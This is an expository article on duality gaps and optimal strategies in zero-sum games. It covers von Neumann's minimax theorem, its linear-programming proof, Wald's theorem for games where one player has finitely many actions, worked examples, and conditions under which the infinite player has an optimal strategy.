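# Duality gaps and the existence of optimal strategies in infinite and semi-finite minimax games

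## Zero-sum games, guaranteed payoffs and the value of a game

The two-player zero-sum game is the oldest worked-out case in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. Two players choose at the same moment, and whatever one gains the other loses. If each player has finitely many choices and may choose at random, then each has a best plan, and the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff to which the second can limit the first. This common number is the value of the game. With infinitely many choices, this result can fail in several ways, and how it fails depends a good deal on whether one player or both have infinitely many choices.

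Player I chooses an action x from a set X, and Player II chooses an action y from a set Y. Neither sees the other's choice. Player II then pays Player I the amount A(x, y), which may be negative, so Player I wants A(x, y) to be large and Player II wants it to be small.

John von Neumann, who proved the central theorem of the subject, modelled games with many moves, such as chess and bridge, as a single simultaneous choice by letting each player choose a complete plan of play. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes the two steps: a strategy fixes what the player will do in every situation that could arise, and expected values then replace chance events such as the deal of the cards. Raghavan's survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives a small example. Player I picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. Player II guesses until the guess is right, hearing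 "high" or "low" after each miss, and pays Player I the number of guesses. Player I has three plans, one per card, and Player II has five sensible ones (for instance, guess 2, then 1 or 3 depending on the answer), so the game becomes a table of three rows and five columns.

In that table, no single plan guarantees Player I more than 1, because Player II may guess the card immediately, and no single plan guarantees that Player II pays less than 2. Randomising removes this gap. If Player I picks the cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, the expected payment is at least 9/5 against each of Player II's five plans. Player II can mix three of those plans at random so that the expected payment is 9/5 whichever card Player I holds.

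A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. We write p for a mixed strategy of Player I, q for one of Player II, and A(p, q) for the expected payoff when the players draw their actions independently from p and q.

### What each player can secure

The guarantee of p is the worst that can happen to Player I who uses it, and the cap of q is the most that Player II can lose, on average, by using q:

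g(p) = the infimum over y of A(p, y)

c(q) = the supremum over x of A(x, q)

The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, and the supremum is its least upper bound. Testing p against pure actions is enough, because A(p, q) is an average of the numbers A(p, y) and an average cannot be less than all of them.

The lower value of the game is the supremum of all the guarantees g(p), and the upper value is the infimum of all the caps c(q). Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, gives a helpful reading of such a pair of numbers. The lower value is what Player I can expect when obliged to commit to p first, with Player II replying in full knowledge of p but not of the action that the draw will produce. For the upper value the order of commitment is the other way round. Moving second with that knowledge ought to be an advantage, or at least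 no handicap, and the proof is short:

For every p and every q, g(p) ≤ A(p, q) ≤ c(q).

Since g(p) does not depend on q and c(q) does not depend on p, the supremum of the guarantees is at most the infimum of the caps.

So the lower value never exceeds the upper value. The duality gap is the upper value minus the lower value. When the gap is zero, the game has a value, equal to both the upper and lower values. The gap is a property of the whole game, not of any particular pair of strategies.

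The same inequality also gives a test for optimality. If g(p) = c(q) for some p and q, however they were found, then p is optimal for Player I because no guarantee can exceed c(q), and q is optimal for Player II because no cap can fall below g(p). The common number is the value of the game.

### Finite games

In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that every finite game has such a pair. For every payoff matrix with m rows and n columns, there are mixed strategies p and q and a number v such that p gives Player I an expected payoff of at least v in every column, while q holds that payoff to at most v in every row. The theorem combines two facts, and later we will see games where one holds without the other. The first is that the lower and upper values are equal, which is the harder part to prove. The second is that there are strategies that attain these values. This follows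 because g(p) is the smallest of n linear functions of p and is therefore continuous, and a continuous function on the closed and bounded set of probability vectors has a maximum.

The French mathematician Émile Borel solved some games with a small number of pure strategies in the early 1920s but, as Raghavan notes, suspected that games in general need not have a value even when the players randomise. Von Neumann presented his work in Göttingen in December 1926 and said that he learned of Borel's only while reading the proofs of his paper; Kjeldsen finds that the dates support him. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet still argued that Borel was the true initiator of game theory, even though Borel had not proved the minimax theorem. Von Neumann's 1928 proof of the theorem was long and topological. Jean Ville, a student of Borel's, published an elementary proof in 1938, and according to *Von Neumann, Ville,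 and the Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used essentially Ville's argument in their 1944 book on game theory. Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, credits Ville in 1938 and Abraham Wald in 1945 with the first extensions to infinite-dimensional sets of strategies. Wald's interest came from statistical decisions.

Today the usual route to the finite theorem runs through linear programming, the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible subject to linear inequalities. Number the rows 1 to m and the columns 1 to n. Player I's problem is to choose p and a number v so as to

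maximise v subject to p₁A(1, j) + … + pₘA(m, j) ≥ v for every column j,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Player II's problem is to choose q and a number w so as to

minimise w subject to q₁A(i, 1) + … + qₙA(i, n) ≤ w for every row i,

again with non-negative probabilities that add up to 1. The largest possible v is the lower value and the smallest possible w is the upper value.

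These two programmes are dual to each other. Each column corresponds to a constraint for Player I and a variable for Player II, while each row corresponds to a variable for Player I and a constraint for Player II. The duality theorem of linear programming states that if two dual programmes each have a feasible solution, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal. Both programmes here are feasible, since any mixed strategy for Player I satisfies the constraints when v is low enough, and any mixed strategy for Player II does when w is high enough. So v = w at the optimum, which proves the minimax theorem.

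Raghavan rewrites the pair to make the duality easier to see. Raghavan first adds a constant to every payoff so that all of them are positive, which shifts the value by the same constant and doesn't change the optimal strategies. Dividing each of Player I's probabilities by v then gives new variables that add up to 1/v, so maximising v means minimising their total, subject to a weighted sum of at least 1 in every column. Player II's problem becomes maximising a total subject to a weighted sum of at most 1 in every row, which is the textbook dual. Conversely, from any pair of dual programmes with m and n constraints, Raghavan builds a game with m + n + 1 actions for each player and recovers the duality theorem from the minimax theorem, so the two results are equivalent for finite matrices.

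### A worked example

This matrix comes from the teaching of Ferguson, author of the textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (2020):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

With pure strategies, Player I can guarantee a payoff of only −1, since the smallest entries of the three rows are −1, −1 and −2. The largest entries of the columns are 2, 2 and 6, so Player II can guarantee only a loss of at most 2, which leaves a gap of 3 between the two guarantees.

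Now let Player I use p = (1/4, 3/4, 0) and Player II use q = (1/2, 1/2, 0). We compute six payoffs, three for p against the columns and three for q against the rows.

| Strategy | Against | Expected payoff to Player I |
|---|---|---|
| p | Column 1 | (1/4)(2) + (3/4)(0) = 1/2 |
| p | Column 2 | (1/4)(−1) + (3/4)(1) = 1/2 |
| p | Column 3 | (1/4)(6) + (3/4)(−1) = 3/4 |
| q | Row 1 | (1/2)(2) + (1/2)(−1) = 1/2 |
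| q | Row 2 | (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(1) = 1/2 |
| q | Row 3 | (1/2)(−2) + (1/2)(2) = 0 |

The smallest of the first three numbers is 1/2, so g(p) = 1/2. The largest of the last three is also 1/2, so c(q) = 1/2. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, and both strategies are optimal. Because p guarantees a payoff of at least 1/2, Player II has no strategy that guarantees a lower payoff than q does. Likewise, q keeps the payoff to at most 1/2, so Player I has no strategy that guarantees more than p does. The pair is also a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

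One way to find these strategies is to guess that neither player uses the third row or column, then make each opponent indifferent between the other two options. If Player I plays Row 1 with probability t and Row 2 otherwise, Column 1 yields 2t and Column 2 yields 1 − 2t, and these are equal at t = 1/4. A similar calculation gives Player II's probability of 1/2. The entries for Column 3 and Row 3 confirm the guess. If c(q) had exceeded g(p), the difference c(q) − g(p), called the exploitability of the pair, would have measured the players' combined room for improvement.

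### What can fail with infinitely many actions

Maxima and minima always exist in a finite game but may not exist in an infinite one. For example, the numbers 1 − 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, have supremum 1 but no maximum.

Suppose Player I chooses a positive integer n, Player II has a single action, and the payoff to Player I is 1 − 1/n. The value of this game is 1. Player I can get arbitrarily close to it but can never reach it, even by randomising, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. For any ε > 0, though, choosing n ≥ 1/ε secures at least 1 − ε. A strategy is ε-optimal if the payoff it guarantees Player I, or the cap it gives Player II, is within ε of the value. In many infinite games, players have ε-optimal strategies but no optimal ones. Holzman's definition of the minimax property for infinite games therefore uses suprema and infima and does not require any strategy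 to attain them.

A game can have a value without having optimal strategies. In a game with a duality gap, however, the lower value is strictly below the upper value, and no sequence of better and better strategies can bring the two together. The standard example is the larger-number game, in which each player names a positive integer and the larger number wins. Even when there is a gap, a player can have a security strategy, which is one that attains the player's own best guarantee or cap. The word "optimal" is best kept for a security strategy in a game that has a value. In the larger-number game every strategy is a security strategy, because none guarantees anything better than the worst payoff.

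The remaining problem arises before either of these, because the expected payoff may not exist. Let Player I again choose n, let the payoff be (−2)ⁿ, and let p give each n the probability 1/2ⁿ. The terms of the expected payoff, each a probability times a payoff, are then −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so the expected payoff is undefined, and p therefore has no defined guarantee. It is unclear what the lower value of the game means until we decide whether to admit such strategies.

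Two assumptions rule out this last problem, and they hold from here on except where a result explicitly drops them. The first is that payoffs are bounded, so some number M satisfies −M ≤ A(x, y) ≤ M for all x and y. The second is that mixed strategies are countably additive probability distributions, which means that the probability that one of countably many disjoint events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. On an uncountable set of actions, the payoff function must also be regular enough to integrate, a condition that Holzman avoids by allowing only distributions that put all their probability on at most countably many actions. Every expected payoff then exists. Gaps and unattained values remain possible, since the payoffs 1 − 1/n and those of the larger-number game are bounded.

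In some games, only one player has an infinite set of actions. These games fall between finite games and games in which both players have infinite sets, and the terminology for them varies. Soyster's *A Semi-Infinite Game* (1975) uses the term for a matrix with finitely many rows and infinitely many columns, and Raghavan, following a 1974 work by Tijs, uses "semi-infinite" for games in which exactly one of the two action sets is infinite. "Semi-finite" refers instead to the finite action set. Its definition requires only that one player have finitely many actions, so it also includes finite games. Either player can be the one with the finite set, because exchanging the players' roles and reversing the sign of every payoff turns a theorem about one arrangement into a theorem about the other.

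## The minimax theorem when one player has finitely many actions

In a semi-finite game, the lower and upper values are equal however large the other player's set of actions is. That set needs no notion of distance, and the payoff need not vary continuously over it. Wald published this result in *Generalization of a theorem by v. Neumann* (1945). *On Borel Probability Measures and Noncooperative Game Theory* (Frenk, Kassay and Protassov, 2002) points out that one can deduce Wald's theorem, von Neumann's theorem of 1928 and Ville's theorem of 1938 from one another. In von Neumann's theorem both sets of actions are finite, while in Ville's both are compact metric spaces, such as closed bounded intervals, and the payoff is continuous. All three theorems are equivalent to the fact that, in a finite-dimensional space, a hyperplane can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. A convex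 set contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a hyperplane is a flat set of one dimension less than the space, such as a line in the plane.

Suppose that Player I has m actions x₁, …, xₘ, that Player II has any non-empty set Y of actions, and that no payoff is below some number −M. Then:

- the game has a value;
- Player I has an optimal strategy;
- for every ε > 0, Player II has an ε-optimal strategy that uses at most m actions.

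The condition on payoffs is weaker than boundedness because it allows arbitrarily large payoffs. Without some condition of this kind, the value may not be finite. For example, if Player I has one action and Player II chooses a positive integer n to make the payoff −n, the value is −∞. The theorem gives Player II only ε-optimal strategies because an optimal strategy may not exist. If the payoff in the same example is 1/n instead, the value is 0, but no strategy for Player II achieves it.

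### A proof from finite games

The proof restricts Player II to finite sets of actions and then combines the results. Let F be a finite, non-empty subset of Y. If Player II must choose from F, the game is finite, so by von Neumann's theorem it has a value v(F), and the players have optimal strategies p_F and q_F. Adding actions to F cannot hurt Player II, so v(F) never increases as F grows. Let w be the infimum of v(F) over all such sets F. It is finite because every v(F) is at least −M, and we will show that it is the value of the whole game.

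For each F, Player I can earn at least w against every action in F by playing p_F. But p_F may earn less than w against actions outside F, and a different F may require a different strategy. We need a single strategy that earns at least w against every action in Y.

Let K(F) be the set of strategies p for which A(p, y) ≥ w for every y in F. This set contains p_F, so it is not empty. The expected payoff p₁A(x₁, y) + … + pₘA(xₘ, y) is linear in the probabilities, so a limit of strategies that satisfy the inequalities also satisfies them, and K(F) is closed. A strategy belongs to all of the sets K(F₁), …, K(Fₖ) exactly when it earns at least w against every action in the union of F₁, …, Fₖ. That union is finite, so such a strategy exists. Any finite number of the sets K(F) therefore have a point in common.

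Only the next step depends on Player I having finitely many actions. Player I's mixed strategies are the lists of m non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They form a simplex, which is a segment when m = 2 and a triangle when m = 3. The simplex is a closed and bounded subset of m-dimensional space, so it is compact. Therefore, if every finite collection of sets in a family of its closed subsets has a common point, the whole family has one. So some strategy p* belongs to every K(F). For each y in Y, p* belongs to K({y}), so A(p*, y) ≥ w. The guarantee of p* is therefore at least w.

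It remains to bring Player II's cap down to w. For any ε > 0 there is a finite F with v(F) ≤ w + ε. Player II can use q_F in the whole game too. Its cap there is still v(F), because Player I has the same m actions in both games. The upper value is therefore at most w + ε for every ε > 0, and so at most w. Together with the inequality between the lower and upper values, this gives

w ≤ g(p*) ≤ lower value ≤ upper value ≤ w.

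All of these numbers are equal, so w is the value and p* is optimal.

Frenk, Kas and Kassay (2004), in *On linear programmming duality and necessary and sufficient conditions in minimax theory*, give a proof of this type. They obtain the finite games' values from the duality theorem of linear programming, and compactness then lets them exchange an infimum and a maximum:

inf over finite F of [ max over p of min over y in F of A(p, y) ] = max over p of [ inf over y in Y of A(p, y) ].

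The left side is w and the right side is the lower value. Player I may choose a different p for each F on the left, but must use a single p against all of Y on the right.

The strategies q_F have finite support. Frenk, Kas and Kassay also show that the value stays the same if Player II may use any probability distribution for which the expected payoffs exist. Since p* guarantees Player I an expected payoff of at least w against each action, it also does so against any of these distributions.

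### Why m actions are enough

The set F in this proof may be large, and q_F may put positive probability on every action in it. But Player II can drop actions one at a time, without raising the cap, until at most m remain.

Suppose that q gives positive probabilities to r actions y₁, …, yᵣ, where r is greater than m. We look for changes d₁, …, dᵣ to these probabilities that add up to 0 and shift Player I's expected payoff by the same amount t whichever of the m actions Player I uses:

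d₁ + … + dᵣ = 0,

d₁A(xᵢ, y₁) + … + dᵣA(xᵢ, yᵣ) = t, for i = 1, …, m.

These are m + 1 linear equations in the r + 1 unknowns d₁, …, dᵣ and t, all with zero constant terms. There are more unknowns than equations, so there is a nonzero solution. Its changes d₁, …, dᵣ cannot all be zero, because t would then be zero too. We can make t ≤ 0 by reversing every sign if necessary.

We add a growing multiple of the changes to q until a probability first reaches 0, which must happen because at least one change is negative. The probabilities still add up to 1, and no expected payoff rises, so the new strategy's cap is no higher than q's. It also uses fewer actions. Starting from q_F and repeating this while more than m actions remain gives a strategy on at most m actions whose cap is still within ε of the value.

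No number smaller than m works for every game. Let both players choose an integer from 1 to m, and let Player II pay 1 if the integers match and nothing otherwise. Player II can hold the expected payment to 1/m by giving every integer the same probability. If Player II uses only k integers, where k is less than m, one of them has probability at least 1/k, and Player I can choose it to get an expected payment of at least 1/k. This exceeds 1/m by a fixed amount, so even near-optimal play requires all m actions.

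### Payoff vectors and the wedge

The theorem also has a geometric proof, which locates Player I's optimal strategy in a picture. All that matters about an action y is the list of payoffs it produces against Player I's m actions,

s(y) = (A(x₁, y), …, A(xₘ, y)),

which we can treat as a point in m-dimensional space. Let S be the set of these points. The game is then equivalent to one in which Player II chooses a point of S and Player I, without seeing it, chooses which coordinate Player II will pay. Raghavan calls this an S-game, after work by Blackwell and Girshick in 1954, and notes its relevance to statistical decisions with finitely many states of nature. There Player I's actions are the possible states, Player II's are the statistician's decision rules, and the payoff is the expected loss. An optimal p is then a distribution over the states for which no rule has an average loss below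 the value.

When Player II mixes finitely many actions, the expected payoffs are a weighted average of the corresponding points. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of S, which we call T. The cap of a strategy is the largest coordinate of its point in T. So Player II can hold the payoff to c or less exactly when T contains a point of the wedge

W(c) = the set of points with every coordinate at most c.

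In the plane, this wedge is the quarter-plane below and to the left of the corner (c, c). As c rises, the corner moves up the diagonal and the wedge grows. The level at which it first reaches T is the upper value, which we again call w. (If T lacks some of its boundary points, the wedge may only come arbitrarily close to T at that level.)

To show that Player I can secure w, consider the open wedge of points with every coordinate strictly below w. It has no point in common with T, since such a point would give Player II a cap below the upper value. Both sets are convex, and a hyperplane separates any two disjoint convex sets in finite-dimensional space. There are therefore a non-zero vector p = (p₁, …, pₘ) and a number b such that

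p₁z₁ + … + pₘzₘ ≤ b for every point z of the open wedge,

p₁t₁ + … + pₘtₘ ≥ b for every point t of T.

No coordinate of p can be negative. If p₁ were negative, we could decrease z₁ within the wedge until the sum in the first inequality exceeded b. We can therefore divide p and b by p₁ + … + pₘ, which makes p a mixed strategy. For every c < w, the point (c, …, c) lies in the open wedge and the sum there is c, so b ≥ w. The second inequality then gives A(p, y) ≥ w for every y. Hence p, which is normal to the separating hyperplane, is an optimal strategy for Player I.

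This argument does not use von Neumann's theorem, so it also proves the finite case. In their version, Frenk, Kas and Kassay assume there is a gap, pick a level strictly inside it and derive a contradiction by separating T from the wedge at that level.

The number m can also be explained geometrically. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is an average of at most d + 1 points of the set. In m dimensions this would give m + 1 actions. But suppose the wedge touches T at a point t* in T. Each coordinate of t* is at most w, so the sum p₁t₁ + … + pₘtₘ at t* is at most w. Since t* is an average of points of S whose sums are all at least w, each of those sums must be exactly w. These points therefore lie in a common hyperplane, which has dimension m − 1, so m of them suffice. Raghavan counts the actions this way for bounded payoffs, first allowing limits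 of points of S and then replacing them with nearby points in S.

### A worked example with value 0.382

Let Player I have two actions and let Player II choose any number y from 0 to 1, with payoffs

A(x₁, y) = y and A(x₂, y) = (1 − y)².

A small y is good for Player II against x₁ but bad against x₂. With a pure strategy, Player I can guarantee only 0, because Player II can answer x₁ with y = 0 and x₂ with y = 1.

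The lower-envelope method starts with Player I. If Player I plays x₁ with probability r and x₂ with probability 1 − r, the expected payoff against y is

ry + (1 − r)(1 − y)².

For each y, the graph of this expression as a function of r is a straight line from height (1 − y)² at r = 0 to height y at r = 1. Player I's guarantee at r is the height of the lowest of these lines at r. The graph of this guarantee is called the lower envelope of the lines, and Player I's best choice of r is where the envelope is highest.

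To find the lowest line at a given r, differentiate the payoff with respect to y and set the result to zero:

r − 2(1 − r)(1 − y) = 0, so 1 − y = r / (2(1 − r)).

This solution lies between 0 and 1 when r is at most 2/3. Substituting it into the payoff gives the guarantee

g(r) = r − r² / (4(1 − r)).

For r above 2/3, Player II's best reply is y = 0 and the guarantee is 1 − r, which falls as r rises, so the maximum lies at or below 2/3. The derivative of g is zero when 2r − r² = 4(1 − r)². Writing u for 1 − r turns this into 1 − u² = 4u², so u = 1/√5. Player I therefore plays x₁ with probability

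r = 1 − 1/√5 ≈ 0.553,

and the guarantee at that r is (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382. Player II's best reply satisfies 1 − y = (√5 − 1)/2, so y is also (3 − √5)/2.

The wedge method starts with Player II and gets to the same numbers with less algebra. The points of S are (y, (1 − y)²), which form a curve that falls from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bends towards the origin. The corner of the rising wedge meets this curve on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal:

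y = (1 − y)², or y² − 3y + 1 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is y = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382. Because the curve is convex, averages of its points lie on or above it, so the wedge cannot reach T any earlier. Player II can therefore play this y without randomising, and loses about 0.382 against either of Player I's actions.

The separating line is the tangent to the curve at this point, with slope −2(1 − y) = −(√5 − 1) ≈ −1.236. The vector (r, 1 − r) is perpendicular to it when r/(1 − r) = √5 − 1, which again gives r = 1 − 1/√5. Geometrically, Player I's guarantee is that the curve lies on or above this tangent.

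### Values as Player II's actions increase

The same game shows how the compactness proof narrows down the answer. The table starts with a set F of two actions for Player II and adds more at each step. The last column gives K(F), the set of probabilities of playing x₁ that earn Player I at least (3 − √5)/2 against every action in F.

| Player II's actions F | Value v(F) | K(F), as a range for r |
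|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.382 to 0.618 |
| 0, 1/2 and 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0.528 to 0.618 |
| Multiples of 1/4 | 7/18 ≈ 0.3889 | 0.528 to 0.578 |
| Multiples of 1/8 | 13/34 ≈ 0.3824 | 0.528 to 0.554 |
| All of [0, 1] | (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.3820 | 0.553 only |

The values fall towards 0.382, and the nested ranges for r shrink to the single optimal probability. Player I's optimal probabilities in the first four finite games are 0.5, 0.6, 0.556 and 0.529, so they do not approach that probability steadily.

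If Y is countable and Fₙ consists of its first n actions, the values v(Fₙ) never increase and converge to w, since every finite F lies inside some Fₙ. If Y is uncountable, a poor choice of finite sets can leave the limit above w. In the example, sets drawn only from the numbers between 1/2 and 1 never give a value below 1/2, because Player I can always play x₁. However, there is always an increasing sequence of finite sets whose values converge to w. It can be built by choosing, for each n, a finite set whose value is at most w + 1/n and combining it with the sets already chosen.

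In the table, a single action of Player II determines each end of a range. With the multiples of 1/4, for example, y = 1/2 rules out values of r below 0.528 and y = 1/4 rules out those above 0.578. This is how the bound of m actions appears on Player I's side. For any m, Player I's strategies that earn at least a given amount against one action y form a convex subset of the simplex, which has dimension m − 1. By Helly's theorem, if every m sets in a finite family of convex sets in that dimension have a common point, the whole family has one. So if, for every m actions of Player II, some strategy of Player I earns at least c against all of them, the same is true for every finite set of actions. By compactness, a single strategy then earns at least c against all of Y.

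Conversely, Raghavan derives intersection theorems from the semi-finite minimax theorem. One is Berge's theorem that if k compact convex sets have a convex union and every k − 1 of them have a common point, then all k have a common point. The proof uses a game in which Player I names one of the sets, Player II chooses a point x of the union, and the payoff is the distance from x to the named set. Player II has an optimal strategy, and can replace a random choice among several points with their average, because the average lies in the union and the distance to a convex set is a convex function. Player II therefore has an optimal point x₀.

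Suppose Player I has an optimal strategy that gives one of the sets probability 0. Player II can then choose a point common to the other k − 1 sets and make the payoff 0, so the value is 0. If Player I's optimal strategy gives every set a positive probability, the distance from x₀ to each set must equal the value. Since x₀ is in the union, its distance to at least one set is 0, so the value is again 0. In both cases x₀ is at distance 0 from every set and so belongs to all of them. Raghavan then derives Helly's theorem from Berge's by induction.

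### When Player II has the finite set

Exchanging the players and reversing the sign of every payoff gives the mirror theorem, in which an upper bound on A replaces the lower bound. Suppose that Player II has n actions, that Player I has any non-empty set X of actions, and that no payoff exceeds some number M. Then the game has a value, Player II has an optimal strategy, and for every ε > 0 Player I has an ε-optimal strategy that uses at most n actions.

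Frenk, Kassay and Protassov state Wald's theorem in this form. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) also gives Player I the infinite action set, and describes the game with a pair of semi-infinite linear programmes. The mirror theorem covers the earlier game with payoffs 1 − 1/n, since Player II has a single action in that game. Player I can approach the game's value but never attain it.

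### What changes when both sets are infinite

If Player I also has infinitely many actions, much of the compactness proof still works. With bounded payoffs, v(F) exists for every finite F by the mirror theorem, and Player II can still use near-optimal strategies from the finite games to keep the expected payoff arbitrarily close to w or below, so w is still the upper value. The proof can fail for Player I because the sets K(F) may no longer have a common point.

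To see why, suppose Player I's actions are the positive integers, and consider the sequence of strategies that choose 1 with certainty, then 2, then 3, and so on. The probability of each integer is eventually 0 along this sequence, so the limit assigns 0 to every integer and is not a probability distribution. With m actions this cannot happen, because the m probabilities add up to 1 at every stage and therefore also in the limit. Raghavan also attributes the failure of the minimax theorem for two infinite action sets partly to this lack of compactness.

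In Holzman's version of the larger-number game, for example, Player I receives 1 if Player I's number is at least as large as Player II's, and 0 otherwise. If Player II may name only the numbers from 1 to n, Player I guarantees a payoff of 1 by naming n. Every v(F) is therefore 1, and so is w. A strategy earns 1 against every number from 1 to n exactly when it gives no probability to any number below n. For any finite set of values of n, some strategy meets this condition for all of them, but no probability distribution on the positive integers meets it for every n.

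Restricting Player I to a finite set instead gives a different value. If Player I may name only numbers up to n, Player II can name n + 1 and make the payoff 0, so the value is 0 however large n is. Frenk, Kas and Kassay show that when both players use finite-support strategies, the lower value is the supremum of the values of the games in which only Player I is restricted to a finite set, and the upper value is the infimum of the values of the games in which only Player II is. There is no gap exactly when this supremum and infimum are equal.

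The lower and upper values can agree even if both action sets are infinite. In another of Holzman's examples, both players name positive integers, and Player I receives 1 if the integers match and 0 if they differ. If Player II may name only the numbers from 1 to n, the value is 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. Player I never receives less than 0, so the value of the full game is 0.

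## When the player with infinitely many actions has an optimal strategy

In a semi-finite game, Player II can bring the cap as close to the value v as desired, but may be unable to bring it down to v exactly. Whether some strategy does so depends on the payoff vectors s(y), which list what Player II pays for the action y against each of Player I's m actions, and on their convex hull T. The exact criterion is:

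Player II has an optimal strategy if and only if T contains a point with every coordinate at most v.

For strategies with finite support, this is the wedge condition at level c = v. But an optimal strategy might use infinitely many actions, and T contains only finite averages.

Let q be such a strategy and let t be its list of expected payoffs against Player I's m actions. No coordinate of t exceeds v, so it is enough to show that t belongs to T. Suppose it does not. Then all of S, the set of payoff vectors, lies on or to one side of some hyperplane through t. The average of the payoff vectors under q is t, so q must give probability 1 to actions whose vectors lie on the hyperplane. We repeat the argument inside the hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer, and continue until only the point t is left. Then q gives probability 1 to actions whose payoff vector is t, so t belongs to S, which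 contradicts the assumption.

Therefore, if Player II has an optimal strategy, Player II also has one that mixes only finitely many actions. Dropping actions from that strategy one at a time, as in the proof of the m-action bound, gives an optimal strategy that uses at most m actions.

A quicker test can rule out an optimal strategy for Player II. Let p* be optimal for Player I, so that A(p*, y) ≥ v for every y. If q is optimal for Player II, the average of A(p*, y) under q is at most v, so q must put probability 1 on actions with A(p*, y) = v. Player II therefore has no optimal strategy if A(p*, y) > v for every y.

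### A two-row game without an optimum for Player II

Let Player I have two actions, and for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on let Player II have two columns,

aₙ = (1, −1 + 1/n) and bₙ = (−1 + 1/n, 1),

where the first number is the payoff against x₁ and the second is the payoff against x₂. If Player I plays (1/2, 1/2), the expected payoff is 1/(2n) against either aₙ or bₙ. The infimum of these numbers is 0, so Player I guarantees 0. If Player II mixes aₙ and bₙ equally, the expected payoff is

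(1/2)(1) + (1/2)(−1 + 1/n) = 1/(2n)

against each row. Since n can be as large as Player II likes, the upper value is at most 0. The value of the game is therefore 0, and (1/2, 1/2) is optimal for Player I.

Player II has no strategy that reaches 0. The two payoffs in each column of the nth pair add up to 1/n, so the two expected payoffs of any mixed strategy have a positive sum, and at least one of them is positive. The same calculation shows that 1/(2n) is the lowest cap Player II can achieve using only the first n pairs of columns.

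Some payoff vectors have first coordinate 1 and approach (1, −1) from above. The others have second coordinate 1 and approach (−1, 1) from the right. The segment between these two limits bounds T from below but contains no point of T. The wedge with its corner at (0, 0) touches the segment at that corner, so it comes arbitrarily close to T without meeting it.

Adding the limit columns (1, −1) and (−1, 1) restores the optimum, because an equal mixture of them has expected payoffs (0, 0). Adding only (1, −1) is not enough. It is then the only column that holds Player I's optimal strategy to exactly 0, so by the test above, an optimal strategy for Player II would have to play it with certainty, but its cap is 1. Mixing it with bₙ in the proportions 2n − 1 to 2n lowers the cap to 1/(4n − 1), which is still positive.

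| Columns available to Player II | Value | Lowest cap |
|---|---|---|
| All aₙ and bₙ | 0 | None; 1/(2n) is available for every n |
| The same and (1, −1) | 0 | None; 1/(4n − 1) is available for every n |
| The same, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 0, by mixing the two limit columns equally |
| All aₙ and bₙ, and (0, 0) | 0 | 0, by playing (0, 0) |

In the last row, T still lacks most of the segment and so is not closed, but Player II has an optimal strategy. A closed T is therefore sufficient for an optimum but not necessary, because the criterion requires only one suitable point.

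### Closed sets of payoff vectors

If S is closed and bounded, Player II always has an optimal strategy. Some sequence of strategies, each using at most m actions, has caps that tend to v. Each strategy is given by m payoff vectors and m probabilities, all in closed bounded sets, so some subsequence converges. The limits of the vectors belong to S, the limits of the probabilities sum to 1, and no coordinate of the resulting average exceeds v. In Raghavan's version, for bounded payoffs, the convex hull of S only needs to be closed. If S itself is closed and convex, Player II has an optimal pure strategy, because every average of payoff vectors is then the payoff vector of a single action.

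An upper bound on payoffs is unnecessary. Suppose S is closed and no payoff is below −M. Some of the payoff vectors in the sequence may now tend to infinity, but their probabilities must tend to 0, since otherwise the caps would grow without limit. These actions can lower an expected payoff by at most M times their probability, which also tends to 0. The remaining actions therefore have a limit with no coordinate above v.

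The two-row game has bounded payoffs, so the only problem is that S is missing two of its limit points. The Farkas–Minkowski condition, which is also a closedness requirement, plays a similar role in linear programmes with infinitely many constraints.

### Conditions on actions and payoffs

The action set and the payoff function are often easier to inspect than the set of payoff vectors. Suppose that Y is compact and that, for each x, the payoff A(x, y) is lower semicontinuous in y. Lower semicontinuity means that whenever a sequence of actions converges to y, the payoff at y is no higher than the limit inferior of the payoffs along the sequence (the smallest number that some subsequence of the payoffs approaches). The payoff may drop suddenly at a limit but may not jump up. Equivalently, the set of actions y with A(x, y) ≤ c is closed for every number c.

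Under these conditions Player II has an optimal strategy, by nearly the same argument as before. A sequence of strategies that approach optimality, each using at most m actions, has a subsequence along which the probabilities converge and the actions converge, this time in Y. Player II's loss under the limiting strategy is at most the limit of the losses along the subsequence. S need not be closed, because Player II only benefits if the payoff drops at the limit.

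An example with a single action for Player I shows why the direction of semicontinuity matters. Let Y be the interval [0, 1] and let the payoff be y for y > 0. If the payoff at y = 0 is 1, the value is 0 and Player II cannot attain it, even though Y is compact. If the payoff at y = 0 is −1 instead, the payoff is still discontinuous, but it is lower semicontinuous and y = 0 is optimal.

Frenk and colleagues (2002) prove that the minimising player has an optimal strategy under these conditions whether X is finite or infinite. When X is infinite, that strategy may have to be a general probability distribution on Y, because the bound of m actions no longer applies.

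Y need not be compact if distant actions give Player II a large enough loss. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2017), in *On the Existence and Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, keep lower semicontinuity and a lower bound on the payoff for each x, but replace compactness of Y with inf-compactness for one action x₀ of Player I. This means that for every c, the set of actions y with A(x₀, y) ≤ c is compact. Player II then has an optimal strategy.

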